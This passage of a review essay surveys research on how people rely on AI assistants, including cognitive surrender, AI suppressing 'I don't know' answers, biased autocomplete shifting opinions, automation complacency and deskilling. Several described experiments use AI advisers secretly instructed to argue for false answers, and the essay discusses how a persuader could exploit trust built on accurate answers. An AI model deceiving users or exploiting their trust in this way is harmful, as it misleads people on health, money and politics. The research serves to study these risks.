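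These differences are real, but the experiments don't test whether they matter, because no participants received the same answers from a mathematics teacher or a textbook's answer key. If people copied a faulty answer key as readily as they copied ChatGPT, the results would show ordinary reliance on a source that is usually right, rather than another system added to the mind.

Ordinary reliance can explain most of what happened. Suppose a participant has seen ChatGPT get 95 of 100 questions right, and then sees it get three right and three wrong in the experiment. Its record is now 98 out of 106, or 92%, which is still far better than the participant's own chances on these puzzles. Shaw and Nave argue that feedback should have weakened deference if people were only responding to how accurate the AI seemed. But reward and feedback together did weaken it considerably, and a few errors shouldn't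 outweigh a long record of success. Ordinary reliance doesn't explain as well why people skipped a check that would have taken seconds, though they may have thought it wasn't worth the effort when nothing depended on the answer.

Shaw and Nave also infer surrender from participants' answers rather than observing it directly. Across the experiments, when participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed its answer 73.2% of the time, which counts as surrender. They rejected its answer and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still failed 7.1% of the time. Someone who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing would be counted as surrendering, as would someone who copied the answer without reading the explanation. "Cognitive surrender" is therefore a useful name for a pattern of behaviour, but the data are weaker evidence of what people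 were thinking.

People defer much less in some other experiments. In one from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy overall, saw an algorithm's answer, and could then change their own. When the algorithm disagreed with them, they switched 32.7% of the time. That rate covers only people who had reached a different answer, whereas Shaw and Nave's 79.8% includes people who would have made the chatbot's mistake anyway. By the rough correction above, a wrong chatbot led Shaw and Nave's participants to miss about 27 of every 46 questions they would otherwise have answered correctly, or close to 60%. The remaining difference might come from the task, or from participants having already committed to an answer, which some designers now require as a safeguard.

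### When people stop saying "I don't know"

If Ruth has no idea what the ballot measure would do, she can leave the question open rather than guess or accept the assistant's answer. That at least keeps her from adopting a false opinion. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on whether access to AI makes people less willing to leave a question open. The 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time. Participants could always leave an answer blank or write that they didn't know.

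In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and those who could consult it declined 6% of the time. A replication found 44% and 3%. In another experiment the AI's answer appeared unasked, as summaries do in many search engines, and the rate of declining fell from 35% to 1%. The AI groups answered more questions but got fewer right. Without money at stake, correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% across the experiments, so some participants must have given up right answers that they knew or could have worked out. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

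Financial incentives only partly restored participants' caution. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and gained or lost nothing for saying they didn't know. When every question came with a reminder of these terms, participants with AI declined to answer 8% of the time, up from 2%, while participants without AI declined 41% of the time under the same terms. Those with AI also asked for its advice less often, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and got 16% of the questions right instead of 11%. At these rates, the average participant with AI would still have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for a participant without it.

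Participants with AI were badly mistaken about it, but answering was reasonable given what they believed. The payment rule made answering worthwhile for anyone who thought they had a better than even chance of being right, and people with AI put their confidence at about 75%. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool because the tool was almost always wrong, but the participants didn't know that.

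Access to AI may therefore lower the confidence people need before they will answer, as Marcoccia and colleagues suggest, or it may raise their confidence while leaving that threshold unchanged. Comparing people who were equally confident with and without AI would help distinguish these explanations. The difference matters for how to protect users. If people are too confident in the AI, better information about its errors should make them more willing to say "I don't know" again. If a fluent answer makes them more willing to commit to an answer whatever they think of its source, such information may not be enough.

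Marcoccia and colleagues also contrast their results with older research on advice between people, in which listeners typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view, which makes the deference to AI look unusual. However, their experiments didn't include a human adviser either, and film trivia, such as the colour of a football shirt, may invite more deference than most subjects because few people have a stake in the answers.

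### From accepted answers to changed opinions

People can copy an answer without believing it, but participants' confidence rose in both sets of experiments, which suggests that they mostly believed what they copied. However, a belief about the price of a ball has little to do with a person's values or politics, and it can change without affecting anything else they think. Experiments on writing assistants come closer to testing persuasion, because they measure people's opinions after they have used a tool whose suggestions favour one side.

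In an early experiment, published by Jakesch and colleagues in 2023, participants wrote about whether social media is good for society while GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, suggested text as they typed. The researchers had configured its suggestions to support one side. In a survey afterwards, participants' own opinions leaned towards that side. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), most had not noticed the bias, and repeating the experiment on a different topic gave a similar result. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in the same article that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded".

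Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) extended this work in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty, voting rights for felons and standardised tests in schools, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, by roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5 according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, an aggregator's summary. If that is right, autocomplete moved people about as far as the single, openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income did in Velez and colleagues' experiment. The same summary reports a shift even when people didn't accept the suggested text, in which case reading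 a suggestion may be enough to change attitudes.

Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that telling participants about the assistant's bias, either before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift in their opinions. Williams-Ceci had expected otherwise, because both methods have worked against misinformation. A writer who knows that an assistant is biased may still not know which of her sentences it has influenced, or what she would have written without it.

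These results fit the momentary effect less well than they first appear to. Someone composing an argument about the death penalty is thinking about the subject, probably harder than Ruth thinks about most of her forty questions. But the participants mostly failed to notice the influence, much as busy customers in the flattery experiments missed a salesperson's less obvious motives. The results show that an assistant can change opinions without its users realising it, but not that unreflective users are the most affected, because the researchers didn't vary how carefully people read the suggestions.

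### How far the rates apply to ordinary use

Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong half the time by design, and Marcoccia and colleagues chose a model and questions that would produce errors. When they tried the same film questions on more capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the models were often right on all but the hardest. The number of false beliefs people took away from these experiments is therefore a poor guide to everyday use. The rate at which people accept wrong answers is more useful. If 2% of the answers to Ruth's forty daily questions were wrong, and she accepted 73% of those, as participants did across Shaw and Nave's experiments, she would accept about four wrong answers a week.

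Her real rate could be higher or lower. People have less reason to suspect an assistant that rarely errs than one that gets every other puzzle wrong, so they will probably accept more of its errors. Decisions about health or money matter more than 20 cents, so people will probably check those answers more. A persuader can choose claims that are harder to check than puzzle answers, but people are also more used to defending their political opinions than their answers to puzzles. Nobody in these experiments was trying to persuade people of the wrong answers, whereas a persuader would respond to doubts with further arguments, as the models in the conversation experiments did.

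None of these studies measured habit either, or varied how long people had used AI before the session, so they can't show whether experienced users check less than new ones. Shaw suggests in the Capitol Forum call that people start by giving AI specific tasks it does well, such as writing code, and then slip into relying on it where it is less accurate. A sensible habit would then become risky without people ever deciding to stop checking, but testing this requires following the same people over time.

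## How does repeated use change the trust people place in an assistant?

Long before chatbots existed, psychologists studied how people stop checking automated systems. They mostly studied pilots, whose work had changed from flying an aircraft to watching the systems that fly it. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, most definitions of automation complacency require a person to monitor an automated system less often than they should and to perform worse as a result. The trust effect is the similar claim that people check assistants too little, and that someone could use this inattention to persuade them.

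### What people miss when a machine usually works

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a PC in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some people, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people were much worse at noticing the routine's failures when the share was constant than when it switched. When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very well regardless of how reliable the routine was.

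Some people in the constant group had a routine that missed many malfunctions, so complacency seems to depend on how consistent a machine's performance is as well as how good it is. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a study in which people caught more failures when a system was less reliable, though they still caught fewer than people who did the whole job by hand. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, operators whose systems fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error.

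A related term, automation bias, means accepting a machine's guidance and no longer looking for other evidence. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias and explained both with a single model based on attention. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Ruth, who reads her assistant's answers between patients and phone calls, is in much the same position.

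### Why less checking can be sensible

Attention is limited, and it makes sense to give less of it to a machine that rarely fails. Suppose checking an answer takes Ruth two minutes and always catches an error, and that an error she misses loses her an hour on average. Checking is worthwhile if more than one answer in 30 is wrong. If only one in 100 is wrong, checking 100 answers takes 200 minutes and saves 60, so she does better by accepting them all. She also has little encouragement to keep checking, because 99 of every 100 checks find nothing.

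Whether an answer is worth checking depends on the stakes. If a wrong answer about her pension would cost Ruth the equivalent of 500 hours' work, a two-minute check is worthwhile even if only one such answer in 15,000 is wrong. But habit can lead her to check pension advice as lightly as she checks recipes, and a persuader needs to alter only the pension advice.

The same thing can happen without a persuader. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, describe a usually reliable diagnostic system that is given a kind of case missing from its training data. It may predict a low risk of cancer with high confidence, and a busy clinician may then stop considering alternatives. Clinicians are least likely to catch such errors when the system has generally been reliable, they are doing several tasks at once and their shift is nearly over.

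### Relying on a machine without overrating it

People can accept too much from a machine without thinking too highly of it, contrary to the assumption behind the trust effect. The psychologist Linda Skitka showed this in an experiment from a research programme with Kathleen Mosier. In *Automation*, Skitka describes 80 students who flew eight simulated flights, keeping a target centred with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always accurate.

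The aid gave no prompt on six of the 100 events in the flights. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, while students who had never had an aid missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid recommended a response that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of these wrong recommendations on average, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Yet the students underrated the aid. On average, they estimated that it had notified them of 81% of events, when it had notified them of 94%. They were right to use it, because they responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events where the aid worked, and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. Someone who could choose which events the aid got wrong would have had a good deal of influence over the students, even though they thought the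 aid was mediocre.

One explanation is that the prompt had become the students' cue to look at the gauges, so they didn't look without one. In *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas (2026) propose another explanation for overreliance that also doesn't require excessive trust. They argue that an AI's recommendation can make one possibility prominent before a person has thought of any others. If an assistant tells Ruth that her rash is eczema, she may read its reasons carefully, find that they fit, and never think of ringworm. Two people who trust an AI equally could therefore rely on it to different degrees because one has more alternatives in mind. Pham and colleagues report no new experiment, but their theory fits Skitka's results better than overtrust does.

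These findings make it risky to measure changes in trust by asking people how much they trust an assistant. It is better to measure whether experience with an assistant changes how often people follow its advice.

### Five conversations with an adviser

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments of this kind. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether a billiard ball or a scale model of the Earth of the same size is smoother. In the first experiment, participants got 49% right, about the same as if they had guessed. They then discussed five of the questions by text message with "an advisor", usually an AI model secretly instructed to argue for a particular answer. Each conversation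 could last up to five minutes, but the average in the first experiment was little more than one.

The adviser built a track record over the first four conversations, arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. Some participants saw the correct answer after every conversation, and others received no feedback. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always argued against the participant's own answer. The table gives the share of participants who then switched answers.

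| Experiment | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1: feedback, participants unsure** | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| **2: no feedback, participants unsure** | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| **3: feedback, participants sure** | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| **3: no feedback, participants sure** | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| **4: feedback, participants sure, AI adviser** | 90% | 55% | not tested |
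| **4: feedback, participants sure, human adviser** | 51% | 45% | not tested |

In the first two experiments, participants had felt unsure about the fifth question, so many would have switched answers anyway. Jones and colleagues put this baseline at 40% in the first experiment. The third experiment was more demanding and better controlled. The researchers randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. An adviser had to talk students out of that correct answer, and few would have switched anyway (below 3%).

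When students got feedback on whether the advice was right, an adviser that had been wrong four times persuaded 21% of them, compared with 67% for one that had been right four times. Without feedback, the adviser that had always been wrong persuaded 48% and the one that had always been right persuaded 38%. That 10-point difference could easily be due to chance, so the adviser's record had no detectable effect without feedback.

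Conversation accounted for much of the persuasion. In the third experiment, some students received only a one-line message giving the adviser's answer without reasons. These messages persuaded 17% of students overall, while conversations persuaded 42%. With feedback, a good record made the messages more persuasive too. They persuaded 25% of students when earlier messages had been right and 6% when they had been wrong. This suggests that people used the adviser's record to judge whether the next answer would be right, rather than forming anything like a relationship with the adviser.

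### Noticing errors without losing trust

In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the adviser disagreed with participants who received no feedback, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was arguing for the truth and 48% if it was arguing for a falsehood. But those who had resisted several false claims were no more sceptical in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

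Even people who reached that conclusion often failed to act on it. In the first experiment, participants who had received feedback on a consistently wrong adviser rated how likely they were to follow its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7. The adviser still persuaded 61% of them in the fifth conversation, much as Skitka's students followed a source that they rated poorly.

They also couldn't tell mistakes from deception. This adviser's wrong answers were deliberate, but when participants were asked whether it had made errors or had followed instructions to mislead them, they rated the two explanations almost equally, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. If Ruth could tell the two apart, she would have reason to check other pension rules after an honest mistake about one, and reason to stop using the assistant for anything important after a deliberate one.

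### Does trust have to be built?

If the trust effect holds, persuasion should grow as people gain experience with an adviser. In the first experiment, this happened only with the adviser that was always right. In cases of disagreement, that adviser's success rate rose from 80% to 95% over the first four conversations. The rate fell from 77% to 54% for the adviser that was right half the time, and from 56% to 35% for the one that was never right. In the second experiment, where participants received no feedback, success rates did not change systematically for any adviser.

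The fourth experiment used a newer model, GPT-5, and adults recruited online. In the first conversation, before the AI had a track record, it persuaded 83% of the participants it disagreed with. After four correct answers, it persuaded 90%, an increase that could have been due to chance. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and "is lost rather than gained".

That summary describes the pattern over time fairly, but it understates the effect of a confirmed record. The 83% figure for first conversations came mostly from cases in which the adviser argued for the truth, whereas half of the fifth conversations involved a falsehood. In a comparison with true and false positions equally likely both times, a good record raised the AI's success from 74% to 90%. In the third experiment, too, an adviser that had been right four times persuaded 67% of students who had seen this confirmed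 and 38% of those who hadn't, in groups of roughly fifty. People seem to defer to an AI at once when they are unsure, but to need some evidence that it is reliable when they are confident in their own view.

High initial trust may also come from repeated use before the experiment. The participants lived in a country where ChatGPT was already familiar, and five conversations can't show how they came to trust it or how they would have behaved without that experience. Their trust also wasn't obviously foolish. Participants were wrong on 45% of the answers they had been at least 90% confident in, and the models could have answered the questions correctly if the researchers hadn't instructed them otherwise. Someone used to honest assistants had good reason to defer to this one and no way to know that it was different.

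These experiments give only modest evidence that repeated use creates unwarranted trust. They give stronger evidence that such trust persists despite repeated use when people don't find out whether the answers were right.

### Human advisers and careful thinkers

The fourth experiment also included human advisers, who had the same instructions to argue for an assigned answer. Across all conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with the participant, people's final answers matched the AI's 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65%. Participants weren't told which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those with an AI realised it was one, so knowing this didn't make them especially resistant.

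A good record helped the AI but did little for the human advisers, probably because they were other participants who often couldn't explain an answer even when it was right. They made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they argued for the true answer, compared with about 5% for the AI. One argued for a true answer by saying that helium makes a balloon defy gravity. Because the experiment compares a fluent AI with amateurs, a professional such as Ruth's accountant might gain as much from a good record as an AI does.

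Participants seemed to tell truth from falsehood somewhat better when the adviser was human. In the fifth conversation, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones, a gap of 32 points. The AI succeeded 78% and 63% of the time, a gap of 15 points. The difference between those gaps could have been due to chance, but its direction is what one would expect if a skilled persuader can make both true and false answers sound right.

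Jones and colleagues found that people high in need for cognition were harder to persuade. Across their first three experiments, an increase of one standard deviation in that trait went with about 4 percentage points less persuasion, while people who rated themselves more expert in the subject were no more resistant. This agrees with Shaw and Nave's findings on puzzles that people can solve by thinking carefully. However, Jones and colleagues measured how often people gave way, whether the adviser was right or wrong, so their result doesn't show that careful thinkers were better at rejecting only the false answers.

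The first three experiments used psychology students at a single American university and an older model, GPT-4.5. The researchers tested the condition without feedback only on these students, and did not pay anyone for correct answers. Five short conversations in one sitting are also a poor substitute for months of use. Someone who asks an assistant forty questions a day might notice signs of unreliability that are too faint to detect in five conversations, or might stop looking for them.

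### Which everyday questions give feedback?

Ruth gets quick feedback on some of her questions. If the assistant gives her a spreadsheet formula that doesn't work, she sees an error message. If it tells her that a dishwasher will fit under her counter, she finds out whether it does when it arrives. On questions like these, she is like the participants who saw the correct answer, and her trust should come to match the assistant's record fairly well.

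For other questions, the feedback is late, ambiguous or missing. Jones and colleagues cite financial, dietary and career advice as cases where the result comes too late for people to learn much from it. A rash may clear up after the wrong treatment because it would have gone away anyway. Ruth's dishwasher may wash well, and she will never learn that a sponsor's payment kept a cheaper and better one out of the comparison. If she votes on the ballot measure, her next tax bill will reflect many other changes too, and nothing will show her whether the assistant described the arguments fairly.

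Most people ask the same assistant both kinds of question, and a good record is most useful to a persuader when they do. An assistant that is accurate about formulas and measurements earns trust that its user may then extend to politics and pensions. The first experiment included a small version of this strategy. After participants had seen four of the adviser's answers confirmed, it argued to some participants for a false answer and succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 71% for an adviser that had been right only half the time. Each of these groups had only about two dozen people, and the false answers concerned the same sort of subject as the true ones. It is still a plausible guess that trust earned on spreadsheets extends to a ballot measure.

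Feedback can also miss manipulation because it measures only satisfaction. If Ruth judges restaurant recommendations by whether she enjoyed the meal, every recommendation may pass, including the paid ones. She can't tell from enjoying a meal whether she would have preferred a restaurant the assistant never showed her.

### When repetition weakens persuasion

Some evidence shows people growing more resistant to persuasion with repetition. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a ten-question quiz while a chat partner tried to steer them towards a right or a wrong answer, chosen at random for each question. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for succeeding.

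Overall, quiz takers chose the answer being argued for 67.5% of the time when Claude was the persuader and 59.9% of the time when a human was. When that answer was wrong, the figures were 45.7% and 35.4%. But Claude became less persuasive over the ten questions, while the human persuaders did not. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to people discovering that the AI was unreliable.

If so, quiz takers learned something that Jones and colleagues' participants failed to learn without feedback. They had twice as many questions to learn from, and the money at stake may have made them more attentive. The researchers had also warned them that their partner's input might not be helpful, but Jones and colleagues gave a similar warning. Quiz takers may instead have tired of the model's manner, which would have made them more resistant to its good advice as well as its bad. A decline in persuasion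 protects people only if they discount false advice more than true advice.

Either way, the decline is limited reassurance about commercial assistants. Claude argued for a wrong answer about half the time, which gave an attentive person several chances to catch it within ten questions. If only one answer in a hundred were misleading, Ruth would have about one chance every two and a half days to catch the assistant, and nothing would distinguish the misleading answer from the other ninety-nine.

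### How experienced users supervise a coding agent

The best figures on repeated use outside experiments come from software development. Claude Code, an agent made by the company Anthropic, writes and edits programs and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it originally asked for permission before each of these actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the requests.

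That figure can't establish that users were complacent. If 97% of the requests were harmless, a perfectly vigilant user would approve 97% of them, and Anthropic thinks most were for safe, routine commands. Measuring vigilance would require planting harmful requests among the routine ones and counting how many of them users approved, much as Skitka planted false recommendations. Anthropic was also explaining why it had replaced manual approval as the default, so it had a reason to emphasise how little manual approval achieved.

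*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that as people gain experience, they tend to stop reviewing each action and intervene only when needed. New users let the agent approve all its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions. Blockchain News reports that the share exceeds 40% among users with 750 sessions of experience. Over the same range, the share of turns in which users interrupt the agent rises from about 5% to about 9%.

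Experienced users interrupt the agent more often, so they haven't just become complacent and stopped watching. They seem to have switched from approving each action to stepping in when something looks wrong. Still, the rise in interruptions doesn't show that they catch more errors overall, because users who have turned off approval requests must interrupt to stop a bad action they could otherwise have refused when the agent asked.

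The Decoder mentions growing trust, more ambitious tasks and steady improvements in the product as possible reasons for the trend. Anthropic's text, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), also raises the possibility that some users wanted the agent to have more independence from the start and only later learned how to change the settings. People who dislike or distrust the agent are also unlikely to reach their 750th session.

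Programming gives unusually good feedback because a faulty program often crashes or fails its tests, so experienced programmers have a better chance than most people of learning when to step in. They are much less likely to learn this from a change that works as intended but also opens a security hole, because the program runs, the tests pass and the agent's record looks as good as before.

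## Do people judge claims less well alone after relying on an assistant?

If the carry-over effect is real, months of relying on an assistant would make Ruth worse at judging a campaign leaflet or a caller who says he is from her bank. Researchers have looked for this effect by letting people rely on an AI, then testing how well they do without it.

### A month of checking news with a chatbot

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to judge whether news pictures and their headlines were real or fake. In each of three sessions, held two weeks apart, participants judged four items alone, discussed the same four with a chatbot, and then judged four new items alone. The chatbot, built on GPT-4o, searched the web for the headline, looked for signs of manipulation in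 the picture, and argued for the right answer for up to nine rounds. Of the 105 people who started, 67 finished all three sessions and passed the attention checks.

Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. Participants who started a conversation with the wrong answer changed it 81% of the time. But participants' accuracy on the new items they judged afterwards was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0.

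The MIT News article *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes this as a decline from before the study started, but both scores come from tests taken just after people used the chatbot. Scores from the start of a session, two weeks after people last used it, are a better measure of the carry-over effect. Those scores were 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, with a margin of error from a 15.3-point fall to a 1.7-point rise. Participants had therefore learned little or nothing about spotting fakes, but they may not have become worse at it.

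The larger decline, in the tests just after chatbot use, came almost entirely from the fake items. Accuracy on these fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items hardly changed. Either people became worse at telling the two apart or the fakes became harder. If people had simply become more likely to call any item real, their accuracy on the real items would have risen.

The study can't rule out that the fakes in later sessions were harder to spot, because it had no group that judged the same items without AI, as Rani and colleagues acknowledge. They spread 49 items across the sessions and don't report checking that the later ones were as easy to judge as the earlier ones. If they divided the items evenly, each session drew on only about 16, so a few unusually convincing fakes could account for much of the decline. Participants may also have been bored by the third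 session, and because they were paid for completing sessions, not for accuracy, some may have hurried through the last few pictures.

### Does it help if the chatbot asks questions?

Rani and colleagues also had a language model classify what the chatbot did in each conversation, and compared this with how well people spotted fakes. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, such as which details a person could verify, people tended to be more accurate on new fakes afterwards (a correlation of 0.29). They were slightly less accurate during the conversation itself, but that correlation was indistinguishable from zero. When the chatbot asked people how confident they were, they tended to be less accurate afterwards (−0.42). When it gave away the answer at the start, people tended to do worse on the items they judged alone at the beginning of sessions (−0.31). Valdemar Danry, who co-led the study,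 told MIT News that AIs that "tell" are more likely to foster reliance than those that "ask".

These correlations are poor evidence for that, though it may be true. Guiding questions correlated most strongly (0.46) with the accuracy of the judgements people made before talking to the chatbot in each session. In the first session, no earlier conversation could have improved those judgements. People who were already good at spotting fakes may have received more questions because the chatbot had less to correct. The researchers also compared up to 21 styles with three measures of accuracy, which could produce about three apparently significant results by chance.

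People's own accounts of what they learned are no more reliable. About a quarter of participants began as sceptics and ended up saying the AI had taught them something, but the group's overall accuracy fell. Rani and colleagues classed 21% of participants as having become dependent on the chatbot and 12% as having grown more sceptical of it, but they quote the same participant as an example of both.

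### A larger trial with a control group

*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in the United States, India and Singapore that included the control group the month-long study lacked. The false items paired real photographs with misleading captions. One paired a photograph of trains in Singapore, taken from a story about fares, with a caption about metros in India.

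The researchers randomly assigned some participants to a chatbot that asked questions in five steps. It asked them to compare the picture with the caption, look at the original caption, and consider the source and the evidence, then summed up with a verdict. Other participants received links to sources or a written explanation, and a control group saw unrelated news.

Immediately afterwards, the chatbot group averaged 3.27 on a five-point scale of how well people told true claims from false ones, and the control group averaged 3.21, a difference of about 0.1 SD. Together, the two groups had roughly 2,200 people. The links and the written explanation did not measurably improve accuracy, but all three kinds of help made people somewhat less willing to share false claims.

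A week later, participants judged claims without help. The chatbot group's score had fallen by 0.10 points relative to the control group's, a drop that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Because the chatbot group had started about 0.06 points ahead, this would leave it roughly 0.04 points behind, which is probably too little to distinguish from no difference. The trial provides good evidence that the benefit disappeared within a week, but much weaker evidence that the chatbot damaged anyone's judgement.

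Some results from individual countries look worse, but Jaidka and colleagues made many such comparisons, and a formal test found no evidence that the effect differed between countries. In India, one measure of the change showed a fall of about half a point relative to the control group, with signs of decline even on claims the chatbot had never discussed. In Singapore, the decline appeared only on claims people had seen the week before, and in the United States there was no consistent effect.

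The two studies have different strengths:

| | Rani and colleagues | Jaidka and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Use of the chatbot** | Three sessions over four weeks | One session |
| **What the chatbot did** | Argued for the right answer | Asked questions, then gave a verdict |
| **Control group without AI** | No | Yes, randomly assigned |
| **Test without AI** | Just after each session, and two weeks later | One week later |
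| **Number of people** | 67 | 2,142 at the one-week test, across all four groups |

Rani and colleagues studied repeated use, but they can't separate its effects from those of time and harder items. Jaidka and colleagues avoid this problem because their control group faced the same claims, but a single conversation provides little evidence about habitual use.

The larger trial also casts doubt on the idea that people will learn as long as a chatbot asks them questions, since they can answer without thinking. In one conversation that Jaidka and colleagues reproduce, the chatbot asked an American participant to describe a photograph of an Amish parade. The participant replied, "I believe that was a good topic", and the chatbot moved on to its next step.

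### Giving up sooner

Judging a claim alone takes persistence as well as skill, because finding a source or rereading an argument is tedious. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, by Grace Liu, Brian Christian and colleagues, reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people on the effects of brief help from an AI. In the first two, participants worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems, and some had a sidebar with GPT-5, which had been given the solutions. The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning, and everyone attempted three more problems alone. The third experiment used reading comprehension questions. Participants could skip any question without penalty, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

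| Final questions, without AI | Solved after AI help | Solved after no help | Skipped after AI help | Skipped after no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1: fractions** | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| **2: fractions, with a pretest** | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| **3: reading** | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed weak solvers from the control group, but weak solvers with AI could stay in by copying its answers. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a pretest without AI, and the difference in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping in that experiment could have been due to chance.

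How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those given the AI said they mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems alone. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. The remaining 12% said they hadn't used the AI, and they solved 89%.

The last figure shows why this comparison is not causal. People who ignored the AI scored 12 points higher than the control group, although both groups worked unaided. The AI can't have caused a difference that large in people who hardly used it. More likely, more able or determined participants chose to ignore it, and a pretest of three easy problems failed to detect this. The same kind of selection could explain part of the gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers.

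The randomised comparison avoids that problem, but its result has two possible explanations. One is that the people who copied answers from AI, as many did, missed a chance to improve without losing any ability they already had. The control group had just worked through a dozen problems and seen the solution whenever they made a mistake. If Ruth is already good at judging leaflets, a quarter of an hour without practice shouldn't make her worse at it, though several years might.

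Liu and Christian's team propose another explanation for the skipping. When an AI finishes tasks in seconds, people come to expect that speed, so working alone feels slower and harder than before. If they are right, Ruth could know how to check a claim and still give up sooner. But the researchers tested people immediately after removing the AI, so it is unclear whether the effect lasts for hours or years.

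There is some evidence of a longer-lasting effect on knowledge. In the trial that Agrawal and colleagues describe, the students who had used ChatGPT still remembered less of the material 45 days later. Richter and colleagues found that people can quickly reject false claims about subjects they know. Learning less about a subject could therefore make someone easier to mislead about it, but the trial didn't test this.

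### Do experts lose their skill?

Some evidence about people who used AI at work for months comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and an AI can mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the centres introduced the AI, they used it on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these procedures before the introduction and 22.4% after.

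The doctors may have grown used to letting the AI search for them. But the number of colonoscopies in the comparison rose from 795 to 1,382, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the season or the mix of patients could have contributed. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, though more of them were men, who are more likely to have adenomas. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They found no change in the number of advanced adenomas per procedure.

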